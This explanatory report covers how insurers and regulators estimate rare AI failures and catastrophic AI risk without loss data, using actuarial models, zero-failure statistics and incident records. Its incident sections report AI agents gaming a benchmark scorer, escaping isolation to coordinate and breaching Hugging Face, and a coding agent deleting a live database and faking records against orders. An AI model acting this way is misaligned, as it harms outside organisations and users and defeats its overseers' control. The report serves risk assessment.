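# Assessing rare AI malfunctions and catastrophic AI risks without large datasets

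## What makes some AI risks impossible to count

AI risk assessment means estimating how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how large the harm would be. Insurers need these estimates to set premiums and coverage limits, and regulators need them to decide what developers must do before releasing a system. Both developed their methods for fires, car crashes and drug side effects, where they had records of harm to thousands of people. There are few such records for AI, and none for the worst harms.

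Some AI failures, such as wrong answers from chatbots, are common and easy to count. When the Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's international think tank, asked businesses about failures of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) that they had "experienced or heard about", 34.7% named inaccurate or misleading information. That figure is not an error rate, but an operator can get one in an afternoon by sampling a thousand answers and having people check them. A single error also tends to cost little. One from Air Canada's chatbot cost 812 Canadian dollars, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington policy institute CSIS.

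Suppose a chatbot gives a lethal medical instruction once in ten million conversations. A tester who reads 100,000 conversations has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the public holds a billion conversations in a year, about a hundred people will receive the instruction. This is a rare malfunction, which happens regularly across all uses despite being very improbable in any one.

An unprecedented catastrophe is a large-scale harm of a kind that has not yet happened, such as an attack with a biological weapon that an AI system helped to design. A rare malfunction has a frequency that testers have not yet found, but an unprecedented catastrophe has no past frequency for them to find, however many ordinary conversations they read. A rare malfunction in the wrong place might set off a catastrophe, but assessing the two risks requires different evidence.

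### From past losses to a price

An insurer with good records estimates expected losses by multiplying frequency, how often a loss occurs in a given period, by severity, how large the loss is when it occurs. If 10,000 shops each have a 1 in 500 chance of a fire in a year, and the average fire loss is $50,000, the expected loss is $100 per shop per year. The insurer charges that plus a margin for expenses, profit and bad luck. It expects 20 fires a year, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so even a bad year costs perhaps 50% more than a normal one. An insurer with only 100 such shops would collect $10,000 a year at the same basic price and, roughly one year in five, would face a fire costing five times that.

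Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on catastrophic AI risk, start from the textbook version of this calculation, the compound Poisson process. Total losses up to time t are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of loss events so far and each Z is the size of one loss. If events arrive at an average rate λ, and sizes average μ whatever the number of events, the expected total is λ × t × μ. That is the shop calculation in symbols. Even this very simple model, they point out, requires a distribution of loss sizes, and nobody can write one down without some idea of what could go wrong.

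The method also needs policies similar enough that one customer's history can help set another's price, which is difficult with AI. In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, the Geneva Association report that first published the survey, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) note that uses as different as driving and medical diagnosis do not form one pool of similar risks. They add that the technology changes so fast that a record may describe a system its owner has since replaced.

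Estimating a failure rate also requires knowing the exposure, which is the amount of use, or the number of insured parties, over which failures can occur. A van that covers 50,000 miles a year has ten times the exposure of one that covers 5,000, so an insurer who knows only the number of crashes can't tell whether a van is driven carefully or just rarely. For AI, exposure data is often missing. CSIS cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, in which the Lloyd's Market Association acknowledged that underwriters collect little data on how their customers use AI.

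The tail of a risk is the small share of losses far above the average. Most motor claims are for dents, but one crash that leaves a passenger in need of lifelong care can cost as much as thousands of dents. An insurer who has seen only dents will set the price too low and not find out for years. In *Insights*, an article for the Society of Actuaries' magazine, Eling, Jia and Wang cite tail risk and legal ambiguity as reasons insurers hesitate to offer high limits on AI cover.

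Accumulation risk is the risk that one cause produces losses for many insured parties at once, as when a hailstorm dents every car in a town. If the 10,000 shops in the earlier example burned together or not at all, still with a 1 in 500 chance each year, the expected loss per shop would still be $100. But the insurer would pay nothing in 499 years out of 500, and in the remaining year it would owe $500 million against $1 million in basic premiums. Selling more policies would no longer make its results steadier, and would increase the loss when the shops burned.

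The AI counterpart of the hailstorm is a fault in a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many firms build their own products. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers cannot afford a provider's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Insurers cope with hurricanes, which also hit many customers at once, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how model faults differ. A hurricane comes from outside, and its damage scales with something that meteorologists measure. A model update that introduces false answers on one class of questions reaches every firm using the model, and there is no obvious scale for its severity.

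### Berliner's criteria and generative AI

Insurers have a standard checklist for judging whether private insurance can cover a risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published it in 1982. Its nine criteria are grouped into actuarial, market and societal. Jia and colleagues applied all nine to generative AI.

| Criterion | What insurance needs | Generative AI, as Jia and colleagues assess it |
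|---|---|---|
| Randomness (actuarial) | Losses occur by chance and with some regularity | Hard to establish without systematic checks on outputs |
| Maximum possible loss (actuarial) | The insurer can pay the worst case | Faulty generated code could disrupt services on a large scale |
| Average loss (actuarial) | A typical loss is moderate | Fines and misinformation can make it high |
| Loss frequency (actuarial) | Enough losses, over enough similar policies, to estimate a rate | Little history and very varied uses, though enough losses should come in the medium term |
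| Information asymmetry (actuarial) | The customer does not know far more than the insurer | Insured firms may neglect safeguards, and the riskiest firms may be keenest to buy |
| Adequate premiums (market) | The price covers losses and customers can afford it | Uncertainty pushes the price up, which hurts small firms |
| Coverage limits (market) | Customers find the maximum payout acceptable | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
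| Public policy (societal) | The cover fits social values | Harmful or biased content may conflict with them |
| Legal permissibility (societal) | The law allows the cover | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

Jia and colleagues grade each criterion as presenting minimal challenges, some challenges, or a violation of insurability under traditional models. They write that maximum possible loss, average loss amount and information asymmetry "stand out", and that all the major challenges are actuarial. CSIS gives two versions of this result. Its main discussion counts those same three criteria as violations, five as strained and one as presenting minimal challenges. Its list of key judgments replaces average loss with loss frequency and describes the other six criteria as at risk. The first version fits the original better, because Jia and colleagues expect loss frequency to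 become sufficient in the medium term, which they would be unlikely to say of a violation.

Jia and colleagues call the grading exercise inherently subjective and offer it as a basis for discussion, and the grades are not backed by a body of insurance claims. For average loss, CSIS offers figures ranging from Air Canada's $812 through a $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by the AI developer Anthropic. It presents these as results of one failure mode, a system confidently generating false content, but the Arup and Anthropic losses don't fit that description. Criminals used a deepfake to defraud Arup, and the Anthropic case was about copyright. The spread in losses is real, but part of it comes from grouping unlike events, which happens when a line of insurance has no settled classes of loss.

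Leung and colleagues reduce Berliner's list of insurability criteria to six and find that hallucination, a model's confident output of false information, substantially meets all of them. Dependence of many firms on one foundation model fails three because losses are not independent, the maximum loss has no bound, and a premium large enough to cover the worst case would be more than customers would pay. These findings are judgements, and the insurers selling AI cover have published no detailed loss histories that could check them. The finding on hallucination also depends on errors arising separately in each firm's system. If a fault in a shared model caused them, insurers would face claims from many firms at once.

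It is reasonable to hope that ordinary wrong answers will produce enough loss data in the medium term. This is much less likely for a failure that occurs once in ten million uses, because developers may replace the model before anyone has recorded enough cases. For an unprecedented catastrophe, there would be no loss data until it happened.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Collecting more records can reduce some kinds of ignorance but not others. The easiest case is a known event with a known probability, such as a shop fire. Drug side effects come close, and Carpenter and colleagues contrast them with AI. Doctors know what liver damage is and what it leads to, but not how often a new drug will cause it at a given dose. Tests on enough patients can usually answer that question. Medicine took over a century to build the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make it possible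 to count side effects.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a harder case, in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Carpenter and colleagues borrow an AI example from the writer Holden Karnofsky. Few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, but an AI system that acted as an expert adviser could give the knowledge to people who already have the desire. This scenario is easy to describe, but records of past attacks can't be used to estimate its probability because such an adviser is new. Someone could still name a number, but there is no observed frequency to check it against.

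Events that nobody has yet described are even harder to assess. Carpenter and colleagues sort all possible catastrophes into those already observed, those imagined but not observed, and those not yet imagined, and they argue that an unknown share of possible frontier AI catastrophes belongs to the last group. They call this condition "radical uncertainty", a term they take from John Kay and Mervyn King. The problem is partly mathematical. In the usual theory, a probability distribution divides a total of one among a set of outcomes, so an analyst who cannot describe the outcomes cannot assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and colleagues concede that some theorists, including Bruno de Finetti, build probability on other foundations.

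Insurers face the same problem. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine writes, in a contribution to the report by Jia and colleagues, that a general-purpose model can respond to so many kinds of requests that anticipating every possible incident is extremely difficult, even when the customer bought the model for one specialised job.

People often assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, a mistake Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem. An insurance premium based only on observed AI losses repeats this mistake because it implicitly gives every unobserved event a probability of zero. In Carpenter and colleagues' model, history would eventually reveal every possible event, but not soon enough to be useful. Writing scenarios helps people imagine these events sooner.

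An analyst does not need to foresee every detail, and can set aside some probability for a broad class of events or for "anything else". Carpenter and colleagues say that analysts have to group the possible pathways, and suggest classes such as disruption of critical infrastructure and military escalation. But grouping loses detail, so an insurer cannot estimate the losses from "anything else", and an engineer cannot test a safeguard against it.

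### What can stand in for loss records

For generative AI, Jia and colleagues recommend simulation where loss history is short. Other substitutes exist as well, and they answer different questions.

- **What could happen?** Reports of incidents and near misses (events that could have caused a serious loss but did not) show which failures have already begun to occur. Systematic lists of scenarios extend the search to harms that nobody has observed.
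- **How often?** Experts can give probabilities for events without a history. For rare malfunctions, experimenters can try to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to detect.
- **How costly?** Insurers can work through an imagined disaster and add up what they would owe under the policies they have sold.
- **Would the safeguards hold?** Testers can attack the measures meant to prevent or limit a harm, and check whether one shared weakness would defeat several of them together.

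Insurers can estimate both the frequency and the severity of fires from the same records of past fires. Most of the substitutes for such records in AI provide only one of the two, and they come from different people working on different assumptions. An insurer has to combine them to set a price or decide whether to exclude AI losses from a policy. The first step is to decide how much evidence a clean test record provides, since many AI systems have no other record.

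## What a record without failures can prove

Suppose a tester runs an AI system n times and sees no failure. To work out how rare failures must be, assume that the runs are independent and that each has the same unknown probability p of failing. The chance that all n runs go well is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean record very unlikely, so the tester can reject any value of p that gives it less than a 5% chance. The largest value left solves

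(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system runs n times without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at that confidence level. People query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At a billion uses a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would require about three billion runs without a failure.

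The upper bound can be far above the true rate. Suppose the chatbot that gives a lethal instruction once in ten million conversations completes 100,000 without giving one. A tester could then claim only that the rate is below 3 in 100,000, which is 300 times the true rate. A chatbot that never gave such an instruction would produce the same record and the same bound.

The same arithmetic works for periods of time. An event that happens on average once a century has about a 96% chance of not happening in a given four years (0.99⁴). The public has had ChatGPT for roughly four years. If those years contained no AI catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/4 = 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. Lowering that bound to one a century would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

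Four years without a catastrophe are still some evidence that catastrophes are rare. If one happens once a decade on average, there is about a 66% chance of seeing none in four years. Someone who began by thinking "once a decade" and "once a century" equally likely should now raise the probability of "once a century" from 50% to only about 59%, even though an insurer's solvency might depend on which is right.

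### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software that controls aircraft. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

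Also in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to verify a similar target by testing. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A single copy would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but they thought few projects could afford to test more than ten.

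They also checked a popular shortcut, which is to record how the failure rate drops as programmers remove bugs and then extend the trend. In one of the six experimental programs they studied, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across all six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, and removing them leaves those that rarely cause failures. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

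Butler and Finelli allow an exception for a system that receives one input a day and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, which would need only about 1.3 years of testing. Chatbots are closer to this case than flight controls are, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But someone also has to decide whether each answer was acceptable. A person who read one answer a minute without stopping would need about 5,700 years to read three billion. An automatic checker is faster, but if it misses half of all failures, the bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/n.

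The best-known version of the calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock from the research institute RAND. The report gives the distance self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and three divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

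That assumes nobody dies. If the cars kill people at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% requires observing 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Less serious events require far fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an incident would be enough for either.

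Britain's nuclear regulators avoided the problem. Littlewood and Strigini report that, under their guidelines, the regulators never assumed a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, however good its record. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

### What prior knowledge adds

Before a car goes on the road, its designers have not only counted the miles it has driven but also run simulations, checked the brakes and learned from earlier models. Bayesian statistics can take this other knowledge into account. An assessor uses it to choose a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and then updates the prior with the test results.

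Littlewood and Strigini show how little a clean test may add. In their model, an observer who knows nothing beforehand and then watches a program run for t₀ hours without failure should believe that

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after 1,000 clean hours there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. In the simplest case, an observer accounts for prior knowledge by replacing t₀ with b + t₀, where b acts like a number of clean hours already observed. Someone who wants an even chance of a million clean hours, but can test for only 1,000, must therefore start with a b of 999,000, so all but a thousandth of the evidence comes from prior belief.

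It is hard to justify any complete prior, and when there are no failures to correct it, a bad choice can determine the result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for less. The assessor states only a probability θ that the system already meets a strict design target ε. From all the priors consistent with that statement, the method picks the one least favourable to the system. For a claim that the failure probability is below p, where p is larger than ε, the confidence after n clean runs is then

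θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the claim is "less than one failure in a million runs" and the design target is a hundred times stricter. The formula gives these numbers of clean runs for 95% confidence:

| Belief, before testing, that the system meets the design target | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |
| 95% | None |

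An assessor with an even prior needs about as many runs as under the rule of three. A 90% prior greatly reduces that number, and a 95% prior removes the need to test, because the assessor assumed the conclusion at the start. Prior knowledge can make a feasible amount of testing sufficient, but much of the final confidence then comes from that knowledge rather than from the tests.

So the assessor has to show where θ came from. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest relying partly on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the vehicle to a stop. These may not need machine learning, in which case engineers can verify them by conventional methods. Fewer of a language model's safeguards can be verified this way, since many are themselves trained models.

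A developer's reputation doesn't help much either. Under a rule that Littlewood and Strigini use, if all n earlier products met a standard, the expected chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If ten out of ten earlier models met it, that chance is 11/12, or about 92%. But we could know that those ten models failed less than once in a hundred million runs only if someone had tested them thoroughly enough to show it. Strigini (2025) also observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expert analyses giving very low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong.

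### Why AI is harder than aircraft software

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same during the test and afterwards. Airliners nearly meet this assumption, but AI developers often replace a model within months. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers and AI researchers, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that risk models built on past insurance claims will always lag behind, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. Repairs also change the system. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be another long run without failure.

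An assessor can apply evidence from an old version to a new one, and Zhao and colleagues extend their method to do so, but the assessor then needs some other reason to think the new version is no worse. The problem is more serious for catastrophes, because newer models can do things that older ones could not. If only models from the past year could have given expert help with a biological weapon, then only one of the four years without a catastrophe is relevant, and the upper bound rises from 0.75 catastrophes a year to three.

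The rule of three also needs independent trials. Suppose a tester's 10,000 runs consist of 100 questions asked 100 times each, and that the model handles any given question either always well or always badly. The tester then has 100 trials rather than 10,000, and the bound is 3 in 100. Real models vary their answers, so the right bound will usually lie somewhere between 3 in 10,000 and 3 in 100, but the tester can't work out where from the number of runs alone.

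Even programs written separately may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Copies of one AI model have much more in common than those programs did, and Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of foundation model deployments.

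Counting uses overstates the evidence most when a fault needs an outside trigger, such as a particular date or a new kind of attack. A year with a billion clean uses a day is then only one year of evidence about how often the trigger occurs. The 95% upper bound on its rate is three a year, however many people use the system. When the trigger occurs, many copies may fail together.

A small sample can mislead an insurer about the average cost of failures as well as their frequency, as it misled the motor insurer who had seen only dents. The danger is greatest when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large losses account for much of the total. Suppose 999 incidents in 1,000 cost $1,000 and the other costs $100 million. The true average is about $101,000. An insurer with records of 100 incidents has about a 90% chance of having seen only $1,000 incidents, in which case it will estimate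 the average at $1,000.

The Pareto distribution, a standard model for large losses, behaves similarly without such an artificial split. The chance that a loss exceeds z times the minimum is z^(−α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.1, only one loss in 100 is more than about 66 times the minimum, but those losses make up about two-thirds of the average. An insurer with 100 records has a 37% chance of having no loss that large among them. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and the average of the records never settles, however many the insurer collects.

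Nobody has enough AI claims to estimate α. Trout and colleagues think the tail is getting heavier, citing a shift from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. A few prominent lawsuits can't establish a trend in the whole distribution, but they show that an average of the 2022 cases would have been a poor guide to later ones.

For the very worst catastrophes, there is a further reason to distrust a clean record. People can only look back on a history that left somebody alive to look. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting gap in the record an "anthropic shadow" in a paper of that name in 2010. If a catastrophe had probability P of occurring in some past period, and people would survive it with probability Q, then the share of surviving observers who find it in their past is

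PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P at one half and Q at one tenth, 1 in 11 survivors would find a trace of the catastrophe in their history. Survivors who took that history as a fair sample would greatly underestimate a danger that had a 50% chance of occurring. As Q approaches zero, so does the share of survivors who find any trace of the catastrophe.

Philosophers dispute how much this "anthropic shadow" should change risk estimates. One objection is that survival is evidence of low danger, since people were more likely to survive if the danger was low. The effect also applies only to catastrophes that kill most potential observers. For example, a failure that shut down half the world's banks for a week would leave plenty of people to record it.

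### What mass use can reveal

The best reply to all this is that AI systems are used so much that they don't have to be assessed on small tests. Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, made the same reply about cars on an engineers' mailing list, where he asked why Kalra and Paddock assumed only 100 vehicles. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. On his assumptions, they would cover the 275 million miles needed for the simpler test in about five months.

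Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, answers that Jones has changed the question. Kalra and Paddock asked what anyone could show before allowing mass use, but a large fleet produces its record only once the public is already riding in it. Accident statistics show that most large airliners have been safe, but an official certifying a new type must decide whether it will be one of the rare exceptions. Jones and Strigini are each right about their own question. An insurer renewing a policy can use last year's record, which a regulator deciding on a release doesn't have.

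One compromise is to expand use in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a scheme by Peter Bishop and colleagues in which safe operation at one stage supports a limited prediction for the next. This keeps the risk small while there is little evidence. Under the formula for an observer without prior knowledge, the next stage could be only about 5% as long as the whole record so far to have a 95% chance of no failure. Assessors with good prior evidence could expand use faster.

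Mass use does solve the data problem for failures that are frequent enough. At a billion uses a day, a failure with a probability of one in ten million per use happens about 100 times a day, or 18,000 times in the six months before a developer might replace the model. Even if users report only one case in a thousand, the developer receives about 18 reports. That is enough to roughly estimate the reported rate, and more than enough to start an investigation.

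If the failure is a thousand times rarer, it happens about 18 times in the same six months, and the developer will probably receive no reports. More use also doesn't help with failures that people don't notice, such as a plausible but wrong drug dose whose effects a doctor blames on the illness. The developer would need to know what share of failures users report, and can't work that out from a count of reports.

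The reports must also contain enough detail. Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should, and a log that records only "failure" does not distinguish between them. They find that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. An AI developer's log would have the same weakness if it counted refusing to give a recipe and explaining how to make nerve gas as one error each.

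Sometimes a record cannot show whether a failure occurred. If the monitor in a self-driving car brakes and there is no crash, an analyst has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, and the result depends on the model used for the reconstruction. The same problem arises when a chatbot refuses a suspicious request, because nobody sees what the user would have done with the answer.

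## Learning from incidents and near misses

Developers keep most of their logs private, so insurers and regulators learn about AI failures mainly from news stories, court cases and insurance claims. The best-known public collection, the AI Incident Database, depends on volunteers who submit and annotate cases, mostly from press coverage. Its incident 1152 involves a Replit coding agent that had been told to change nothing. According to Trout and colleagues, the agent deleted a live database and created about 4,000 fake records.

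The database omits failures that no journalist or volunteer hears about, as well as those that even the system's owner does not notice. Trout and colleagues say that growing public interest in AI leads to more reports, while failures that have become routine get fewer. They suspect that under-reporting has a much stronger effect.

Court cases come with more detail, but many suits end in private settlements, and others take years. The counts also depend heavily on which cases are included. After removing duplicates, Trout and colleagues found 411 AI disputes in a litigation database at George Washington University. They also cite a press report that American consumers filed about 800 suits in 2025.

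Insurance claims include the size of the loss, which news stories often omit. But insurers see only losses that a policy covers and that exceed the customer's deductible. As of March 2026, according to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that do not mention AI, so an insurer may record a claim involving an agent as ordinary professional negligence. Insurers also keep their claims data from competitors, and have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

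In *Artificial Insurance*, Kenneally (2025) concludes that incident databases offer qualitative insight but too little data for actuarial models. She used them to help draw up 15 categories of AI risk and check which existing insurance policies would cover each. One well-documented case may be enough for that purpose. To estimate a rate, an analyst also needs the exposure, which none of these sources records.

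### Incidents per use

Trout and colleagues wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per vehicle mile. No public data provides such a rate, so they asked whether incidents or use had grown faster between 2023 and 2025. They scaled each data series so that its first year equaled 1, then averaged the series into two indices, one for incidents and one for use.

The incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the number of accounts Anthropic banned. The usage index combines users of ChatGPT and Gemini, messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models processed, and business spending on access to models. It counts business spending twice because the other series mostly measure consumer use. Some of the series were also compared in pairs.

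| Incidents | Use | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Final ratio, as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index, 2023–2025 | Combined index | 3.8 times | 19 times | 20% |
| AI Incident Database, 2023–2025 | Business spending | About 2 times | 25 times | 9% |
| Lawsuits, 2023–2025 | Business spending | About 3 times | 25 times | 12% |
| OpenAI's content moderation, 2024–2025 | Messages to ChatGPT | 5.1 times | 5.8 times | 88% |

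On the combined figures, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. To check the result, Trout and colleagues removed each series in turn, and then each pair, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. It rose sharply in the version without the incident database and the lawsuits, which left only the companies' disclosures. Trout and colleagues attribute this rise partly to missing data for 2023.

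Removing one series at a time cannot reveal a bias that several of them share. Suppose newspapers report at most 100 AI failures a year. If use grows tenfold while the true failure rate stays the same, there are ten times as many failures, but newspapers still report 100, so the ratio of reported failures to use falls by 90%. Comparing OpenAI's moderation with its own messages avoids this problem, and that ratio fell by only about 12%. Trout and colleagues suggest that better detection may have hidden a larger improvement. This is plausible, since a company that searches harder finds more, but an outsider cannot separate the two effects.

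They call their conclusion directional. It rests on three years of data, and the incident index mixes actual harms with misuse that companies stopped and unproven allegations. The analysis gives no absolute failure rate or distribution of losses. Even if the ratio did fall, insurers pay for incidents, and the incident index nearly quadrupled in two years.

### Borrowing a scale for severity

An analyst without AI insurance claims to study can use accidents that resemble AI failures to get some idea of how large losses might be. A documented loss from such an accident is called a loss anchor and is used to check the scale of an estimate. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, collected 31 loss anchors for a method they call trace-economic underwriting. An insurer using this method would combine the log of an agent's actions on one task with the value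 of what the customer had at stake.

Xu and colleagues use losses from past incidents only to check that their assumed severities are plausible. Most of these losses did not involve an AI agent. The smaller ones include Air Canada's $812 loss and a $5,000 penalty for lawyers who filed invented citations. Knight Capital's faulty trading software cost $460 million in 2012. The largest loss, from the 2024 cyberattack on the payments company Change Healthcare, is $2.3 billion, although that figure is a company projection.

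To check for missing types of loss, they went through 10,037 security incidents in the public VERIS Community Database. All but one fitted at least one of their types, and 93% involved exposure of private or secret data. They do not treat the 93% as a forecast for AI agents, whose mix of failures may be very different.

In one example from Xu and colleagues, an agent repairs the way a program reads dates and then runs the change on a company's live database. They put the possible loss at $29,200 and the probability of failure at 22.1%, giving an expected loss of $6,453. Records of past database failures could help anchor the $29,200, but not the 22.1%, which comes from a formula with default constants. Any error in that probability carries over directly to the expected loss.

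An expert review left 295 of 300 of Xu and colleagues' risk labels unchanged, but they concede that this does not confirm the dollar amounts. Publicly known losses also tend to be large, because small ones seldom make the news. The anchors are therefore a better guide to how far the scale extends than to what a typical failure costs.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. The intrusions were real, but the harm was small compared with what such access could allow, so they count as near misses in an assessment of catastrophic risk.

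The largest of these incidents began on 8 July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit known software flaws. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents assigned to them began looking for ways to trick the scoring program. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents, but they found that they could leave one another messages through a shared software tool. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

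Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) published its first statement five days later. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days. They found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected to the tests, and reported no effect on other customers' models or data.

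OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour began more than two months before the attack, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. Both articles draw on OpenAI's own technical report. METR could not check the earlier incidents because they were outside the scope of its investigation.

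The two teams of investigators also disagree about what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, while METR found that they were mostly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The difference matters for prevention because protecting the answers better would not remove their reason to study the scorer. METR read more of the agents' reasoning, but its three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyze. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

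Other disclosures followed. Anthropic announced at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026). *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that Meta had also found that its systems broke into places they should not have.

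Incidents at different developers may not be separate pieces of evidence. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that incidents at all three developers involved one outside testing company. If that company's test environments had a common weakness, the incidents could have one cause.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many such incidents there have been. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of agents but had told state investigators of more than 80. No court has tested the claim yet, but if it is right, the public record included at most a third of the company's cases. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. The figures presumably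 differ this much because definitions vary and some reports are missing.

### A path without a rate

The July attack showed that agents can get around their isolation, coordinate in large numbers and attack an outside company. Before 2026, a sceptic could reasonably have called this chain of events speculative. One confirmed case answers that objection as well as a hundred would.

The developers have not published how many comparable tests ran without trouble, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate of such attacks. For most purposes, the attack by the 700 agents counts as one event, because they were reading the same messages and pursuing the same projects. Even if it were known to be the only such attack in 1,000 comparable test campaigns, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about one attack in 40,000 campaigns to one in 180.

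Even a well-measured rate would apply only to similar conditions. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and given the agents hacking tasks, some of them impossible, whereas most customers ask for help with ordinary work under full safeguards. The cluster of disclosures between July and September also does not show that incidents became more common in those months. After the July attack, outside researchers and OpenAI found more incidents, according to NPR, so the dates may partly reflect when people started looking.

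### How much worse it could have been

Nuclear regulators have long tried to learn from near misses. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. Eighteen months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island after much the same sequence of events.

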